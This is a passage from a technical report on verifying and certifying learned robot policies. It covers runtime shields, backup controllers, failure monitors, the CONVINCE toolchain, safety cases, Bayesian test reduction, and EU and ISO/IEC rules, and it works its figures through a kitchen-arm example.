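The shield enforces requirements written in linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold over a whole run and uses no probabilities. With the shield, none of the five policies had a collision. It changed between 5% and 11% of their actions, but checking every decision made the robot's computation 31 to 40 times slower.

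To reduce this cost, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions. A sampling program first identified regions that were probably safe, and a formal verifier then confirmed them. The robot could switch the shield off in the confirmed regions, because the policy's own decisions there were provably safe:

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
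| Share of decisions that still used the shield | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Slowdown with the shield on only where needed | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

To save time, the researchers skipped the formal verification for Mapless Navigation, a task in which a robot finds its way using only its own sensors. Some regions without a shield may therefore contain unsafe inputs.

The faster version is harder to combine with continued learning because any change to the policy's weights makes the map of safe regions out of date. The robot then has to keep the shield on all the time until it has a new map. Verifying the map took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours for each policy on a computing cluster. In contrast, a program generated the Particle World shield in under three seconds, and the same shield worked for all five policies.

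Corsi and colleagues also mention that the designer must know how the environment behaves and express the requirements in logic. A shield guarantees that an action meets those requirements, but the action may be a poor one for the task, as the lower success rates in the FEARL tests showed.

### Backup controllers

A developer can give the robot a simpler backup controller instead of correcting single actions. Before the learned policy takes each action, a program checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. The developer has to verify only the backup and the switching rule, so the learned policy can be as complicated as necessary. A stochastic barrier function can provide the switching rule.

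For the cart that approaches a wall at 3 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², the backup is full braking, which takes 2.25 metres. The cart travels another 3 centimetres if the program takes 10 milliseconds to decide, and 1.2 metres if the check makes the decision 40 times slower. With the slower decision, the backup has to take over while the cart is still 3.45 metres from the wall. A slow check therefore makes the robot more cautious or, if the designer forgets to allow for the delay, unsafe.

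Braking works for the cart because a stationary cart is safe. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over. A robot that stops while lifting a person out of bed leaves them suspended, and an arm that stops in front of a moving person may still be hit. For the lifting robot, a safe backup might be to lower the person back onto the bed. That requires a model of the person and the bed, so the backup is almost as hard to verify as the original task.

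Even where stopping is harmless, a robot that often stops is not much use. *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots* (Klauck, 2025) describes this conflict for a robot vacuum cleaner, which has to avoid damage and getting stuck but also has to clean close to obstacles and in narrow corners.

### Warning of a failure

A monitor observes the robot and raises an alarm, but may leave the response to a backup controller or a person. Some monitors check explicit rules, such as a minimum distance from people. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* used such monitors for a simulated rover in a nuclear facility. They checked only the messages that the rover's software components sent to one another, so they required no model of the rover. This makes them suitable for a large neural network that nobody can analyse, but they can detect only violations that someone has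 described in advance.

For diffusion, flow-matching and vision-language-action policies, a monitor can also look for signs that the policy is in unfamiliar surroundings. One sign is an observation that differs greatly from the training data. Another is disagreement between several actions sampled for the same observation, or between the policy's last planned movement and its current one. Disagreement can be harmless, since there may be two good ways round an obstacle. A policy can also make the same mistake in every sample, leaving no disagreement to detect.

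The developer turns such a score into an alarm by choosing a threshold. A simple method is to record the highest score in each of n successful runs and set the threshold at the largest. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, the probability that its score exceeds the threshold is at most 1/(n + 1). The false alarm rate is at most 5% on average with 19 recorded runs and at most 1% with 99. This bound does not guarantee that the monitor detects any failures.

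Suppose a monitor warns of 90% of the arm's collisions and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe tasks. In 1,000 tasks, the arm with q = 0.5 would have about 10.5 collisions. The monitor would give about 9.5 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so 16% of its warnings would be correct. For an arm that already meets the bound of 0.001, that share falls to 2%. At 20 tasks a day, the owner would get about one false alarm a day and probably start to ignore the warnings.

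If every correct warning prevented a collision, the risk of the arm with q = 0.5 would fall to 0.00105, just above the bound. Meeting the bound requires a detection rate of at least 90.5%. To support that at 95% confidence, the developer needs 31 collisions, all of which the monitor predicted. The arm takes about 2,900 tasks to produce that many, nearly as many as the 2,995 clean runs needed to test a policy directly. Simulated failures are much quicker to collect, but the monitor's detection rate in a simulator may not match its rate in a home.

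A correct warning also has to come early enough. The cart needs at least 0.75 seconds of warning to avoid the wall. With half a second, it still hits the wall, though at 1.7 m/s instead of 3 m/s. At N, a warning doesn't help the arm, because the arm has no other action to take. Developers should report how many warnings came in time for the robot to respond, since the average warning time can be long enough even when many warnings are late.

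If "failure" means only that the robot doesn't complete its task, a monitor that predicts failure can miss harm along the way, such as the violations that SafeVLA-Bench found in successful runs.

### CONVINCE

In slides from 2015, Pathak and colleagues wrote that their research agenda would move from demonstrable safety to "monitorable safety", in which a robot recognises actions that lead to undesirable events. Armando Tacchella, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, later worked on CONVINCE, an EU project that combines demonstrable and monitorable safety.

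*Towards a Verifiable Toolchain for Robotics* (Street, Warsame and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolchain in which developers model the robot's hardware functions, its basic skills and the program that coordinates them. This program is usually a behaviour tree, a diagram of conditions and actions that the robot evaluates repeatedly. Before deployment, a model checker checks the models of the whole system, and another tool generates monitors. While the robot runs, the monitors raise an alarm if the robot breaks a requirement or enters a state that doesn't fit the models. If the robot recognises the problem, it uses a stored recovery. Otherwise, a planner searches for the cause and a way out, and the robot stores the solution for next time.

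The project applies these tools to a vacuum cleaner, an assembly robot and a museum guide. One of Klauck's example requirements for the vacuum cleaner is that its maximum probability of getting stuck stays below a threshold, which has the same form as the arm's collision bound.

The model checkers in CONVINCE mostly use statistical model checking, which simulates many runs of the model and estimates how often they meet the requirement. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) used it to check whether the assembly robot would start a recovery within a set time if a block fell from its gripper. The model had 14 state machines, and the check took less than a second.

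The estimated probability of meeting the requirement was 0.499. The recorded runs showed that the robot checked for a fallen block only before it started moving, so it never noticed a block that fell on the way. In the model, this happened half the time. The developers changed the behaviour tree so that the robot kept checking, and the estimate rose to 1.

The permitted error was 0.01, so an estimate of 1 shows with 95% confidence only that the true probability is at least 0.99. This leaves room for a failure probability of 0.01, ten times the arm's bound of 0.001. The fault was also easy to find because the chance of a fall was high. If blocks had fallen once in 1,000 runs, the estimate would have been about 0.999, which is within the permitted error of 1. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

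Street and colleagues say that nothing formally guarantees that an abstract model matches the component it describes, which is why monitoring is so important in their design. CONVINCE's overview of the toolchain says that the monitoring tool, MOON, so far checks only requirements and that checks against the models are planned, but the tool's own page, CONVINCE's *MOON (MOnitoring ONline)*, lists both kinds of check as included. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report up to September 2024, the verification tools had worked on complete systems representing simplified versions of the three robots.

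CONVINCE also only partly addresses learned policies. Its tools can check a behaviour tree in detail, but a neural network that grasps objects would be one component in that tree. The developer would have to describe the network with an abstract model, such as a success probability, and would need separate evidence to support that model.

Few developers use such tools yet. In the project's survey of 60 people who build autonomous systems, 88% relied on simulation and 78% on manual tests, while only 15% used model checking. However, 78% wanted a more systematic way to test or verify their systems.

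Monitoring can correct a wrong probability only slowly. Suppose the repaired arm's collision chance at N is 0.05 instead of 0.02. At 20 tasks a day, the arm passes N about once a day. It takes roughly 190 passes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% false alarm rate. That would take more than six months, and the arm would collide nine or ten times in that period. A thousand arms would make 190 passes in under five hours, but pooling their data would give an average across homes, which could obscure a higher collision rate in the one home where the obstacle is too close.

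## Combining tests, proofs and monitoring in one safety argument

A developer who wants to sell the arm has to show how its trials, proofs and monitoring data fit together. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The argument divides a top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each.

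### A safety case for the arm

The top claim is that the arm, in the kitchens it is meant for, collides in at most one task out of a thousand. One way to divide it is:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | When to renew the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the policy's collision risk is at most 0.001 | Model checking | The policy or the model changes |
| The model's probabilities are right for these kitchens | Real passes near the obstacle, real detours | The hardware or the kitchen changes |
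| The arm can tell whether it is near the obstacle | Trials of the detector | The camera, lighting or obstacles change |
| The arm runs the policy that passed | Comparison of the installed weights with the approved ones | After every update |
| The kitchen still matches the model | Monitoring | Continuously |
| The requirement covers every serious harm | Hazard analysis, trials with users | The task or the users change |

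Only a proof can fully support the first sub-claim. A detour can fail any number of times, so the model contains infinitely many paths from F to a collision. Simulated runs sample some of these paths, while the equation for the risk at F adds up all of them. The second sub-claim requires trials, because calculations within the model cannot show that the real collision chance at N is 0.05 instead of 0.02.

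The top claim needs all six sub-claims to be true. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 30%.

Dividing the claim helps when something changes. If the owner makes the arm faster, the developer can repeat the model check in seconds and keep the trial data. If someone moves the obstacle, the developer needs new trials. The main weakness is that the argument can omit a problem, such as the arm spilling coffee on its detours, and a reviewer could approve the evidence for the first five rows without noticing the omission.

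### One handover, three kinds of evidence

Webster and colleagues compared model checking, simulation and human trials on the same task, which they call corroborative verification and validation. Their robot, BERT 2, holds out an object and lets go when its sensors report that the person is looking at the object, touching it and pulling. The study did not involve a learned policy, but the same comparison would work for one. The estimated success rates were:

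| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with PRISM | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 handovers | (not repeated) |

The model and the simulation disagreed because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object while carrying it, which nobody had considered when building the model. The simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of runs, but the real robot dropped it only three times when the researchers had it pick up and carry the object 100 times. They traced the difference partly to default values for the simulated materials and joints.

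The human trials revealed other failures. Of the 12 failed handovers, two were drops. In seven, the volunteer pulled too gently for the robot to detect the pull, and in three the motion-tracking system lost the object's position.

Webster and colleagues then put the measured sensor failure rates into the model, but the result stayed at almost 100%. This was because the rates described whole handovers, while the model applied them to single sensor readings and let the robot keep reading for up to 100 seconds. A sensor that misses 7% of readings independently will soon get one right, but a person who pulls too gently probably keeps doing so. When the model used one outcome per sensor for each handover, the result fell to 90.0%. Adding drops reduced it to 88.2%.

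The last correction came from the simulator, where the control program crashed once in 500 runs because the motion planner didn't respond in time. At that rate, a set of 100 human trials would miss the fault 82% of the time. Including the fault in the model gave 88.0%.

The final agreement between the three results is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had tuned the simulator to the trials and taken most of the model's failure rates from the same trials, so the results were bound to be close. The ± 0.1% in their reported average of 87.9% describes only how well the methods agree. The 100 trials alone are compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 94%. That is enough to conclude that the rate is below the 95% required on a production line and above the 60% required in a laboratory, at least for people like the volunteers, eight of whom worked or studied in robotics.

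The disagreements were more useful, since they exposed a missing hazard, unrealistic physics and a misapplied probability. For other requirements, some methods produced no evidence at all:

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold if the person isn't ready | Probability 1 | 53 cases, no violation | No cases |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | 63 violations in 500 runs | 20 violations in 98 runs |
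| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | No cases | 90 cases, no violation |

In the first row, every volunteer was ready, so the trials never tested the rule. The simulation also defined "ready" by what the sensors reported, so a sensor error could not count as a violation.

### Using a proof to shorten a test

The calculation that requires 2,995 clean runs does not use anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the robot's possible risks. However, few developers could justify a complete distribution, and when a test has no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior.

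Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only a probability θ that the risk is at most ε, where ε is stricter than the required bound p. The method then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. If n runs have no failures, that distribution puts probability θ on a risk of exactly ε and the rest on a risk just above p. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the robot meets the bound is then at least

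θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to the desired confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

Their main example uses the human death rate from the RAND study as the bound for driverless cars. If the developer is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of RAND's 275 million. If the developer is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million.

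For the arm, let p be 0.001 and ε be 0.0001, values that Zhao and colleagues also use for less demanding cases such as offshore inspection. At 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence θ that the risk is at most 0.0001 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

For the 90% row, an arm with a risk of 0.0001 passes 830 runs with probability 0.920, and one with a risk of 0.001 passes with probability 0.436. Given the prior, the probability that an arm that passes meets its bound is 0.9 × 0.920 / (0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.436) = 0.95. The 95% in the ordinary test is not the probability that the arm meets its bound, so the two run counts support different claims.

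A proof can supply the prior only if the proven risk ε is below the required bound p. The repaired policy with q = 0.045 has a proven risk of exactly 0.001, which equals p. Failure-free runs then cannot distinguish the favourable case from the unfavourable one, so the confidence stays at θ however long the test lasts. The developer could lower q to 0.0045, which reduces the proven risk to 0.0001 and adds about 0.11 steps per task.

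### Where the prior confidence comes from

The main objection is that the number of test runs depends on the value of θ, which is hard to justify. For the arm, θ is the probability that the proof's premises are close enough to reality to keep the risk within 0.0001. It has to allow for a miscounted collision rate, a dirty camera and a dog that nobody modelled. Lowering θ from 90% to 80% doubles the number of runs the arm needs, and a developer who claims 95% does not have to test the arm.

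In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest checking how many similar systems that passed similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The developer should then lower this figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. That could work for railway signals or reactor protection software, but verified learned robot policies have little such history. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem". They see the best prospects in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods.

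The developer also must not count the same evidence twice. If 1,000 clean runs helped to establish the model's probabilities, and therefore the prior, none of them can count toward the test's 830 clean runs.

The method requires many more miles after a failure. With one death and a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the cars would need 3.88 billion miles even with a 90% prior, compared with 243 million by the classical calculation. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a death is now nearly impossible for a good car, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

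### Carrying evidence over to a new policy

The 2020 extension by Zhao and colleagues also covers a system that changes or moves to a new place. The developer states a probability φ that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new one needs another 19 million if φ is 99%, or 170 million if φ is 80%.

By the same formula, an arm that has passed its 830 runs needs 242 more after an update if φ is 99%, and 2,190 more if φ is 80%. The second figure is higher than the original 830 because the calculation includes no proof for the new policy, only a comparison with the old one. A developer who repeats the proof and can again justify 90% confidence could start again with 830 runs.

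Greedy repair could support a high φ, since it provably never raises the risk from any state in the model. But if the model is wrong, a repaired policy can be more dangerous than the original, so φ needs the same kind of justification as θ.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive of 2006. The new regulation excludes motor vehicles, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage rules, so it may not cover some household robots.

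The Regulation applies its strictest assessment procedures to certain categories of machinery, including safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. It reserves these procedures for machinery that poses a serious potential risk and meets a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. The arm's learned policy might not fall into this category if a separate conventional device stops the arm near people. A learned detector that triggers this stop would fall into it if the detector's behaviour is "self-evolving".

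The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include that term. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a company that publishes compliance advice, takes the broader view that a trained network counts even if its weights never change after training, because its behaviour came from learning. On that reading, most machine learning in safety functions would need the stricter assessment.

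Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves.

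Manufacturers of all machinery must also prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during learning. The second check that Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella proposed for the owner's home could do this, because the robot adopts a new policy only after the policy passes.

These control-system requirements set no numerical risk bound and do not call for formal proof. One of them is that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, but this is not absolute. If an objective cannot be met with the state of the art, manufacturers only have to come as close to it as possible.

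More detailed rules for AI in machinery are still to come. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. As of August 2026, there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation.

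### Robot and software standards

| Standard | Main subject | What it asks for | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their work cells | Risk assessment and protective functions, such as stops and speed limits | Not required |
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Electronic and programmable safety systems | A development process and failure limits that depend on the risk | Recommended for software at the higher safety levels |
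| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly driverless vehicles | A safety case | Optional evidence |

ISO 10218 suits a factory arm better than a kitchen arm because it covers industrial robots. It requires protective functions that work alongside whatever program moves the arm, so a manufacturer can meet much of the standard without analysing the learned policy.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or 340 years for one system. The standard recommends formal proof of software at levels 2 and 3, and more strongly at level 4. It also accepts "proven in use" arguments, which rely on operating records. Both approaches assume that engineers wrote the software to a specification, but a learned policy has no such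 specification for its individual weights.

UL 4600 leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. A proof about a learned policy could support one claim in the safety case, and an assessor would judge whether the proof's premises hold for the real product.

Neither these standards nor the Machinery Regulation requires a formal proof for a learned policy. IEC 61508 explicitly credits proofs about software, but it doesn't specify how much a proof about a neural network should count. A manufacturer who verifies a policy therefore cannot expect a fixed reduction in testing.

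### Regulators without access to the policy

A regulator may not be able to inspect a company's neural network. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) propose that the regulator write safety rules in signal temporal logic, run the robot as a black box and have a program check the recordings. The program gives each run a positive score if the run obeys the rule and a negative score if it doesn't. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, a run with a top speed of 102 km/h scores −12. The regulator reports the average score, the worst score and the average violation, and the designer uses these to retrain the policy.

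The researchers played both roles themselves, with a racing game and a small wheeled robot. The share of 100 simulated runs that obeyed each rule changed as follows:

| Rule | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Racing: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Racing: don't accelerate until a sharp turn is nearly over | 87% | 95% |
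| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because they counted the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27. In the abstract, they also report a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real robot, but this figure matches the simulated gain, and they describe only a smoother path in their account of the real runs.

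The scores show how severe violations are, which a pass rate does not. After retraining, only one racing run in 100 broke the track rule, but that violation was as severe as the worst one before retraining. Violations of the rule on accelerating in turns became rarer but more severe on average.

The method that the paper calls formal verification has formal rules, but its evidence is still a sample of runs. Sakano and colleagues say it addresses neither coverage nor rare events. Every run of the racing game had the same starting conditions and surroundings, so the runs differed only through the policy's random choices. One violation in 100 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%. A regulator who wanted to hold the arm to a bound of 0.001 this way would still need 2,995 runs without a violation in representative kitchens. Using a proof to shorten that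 test would require the developer to hand over the policy, the model and the data behind the model's probabilities.
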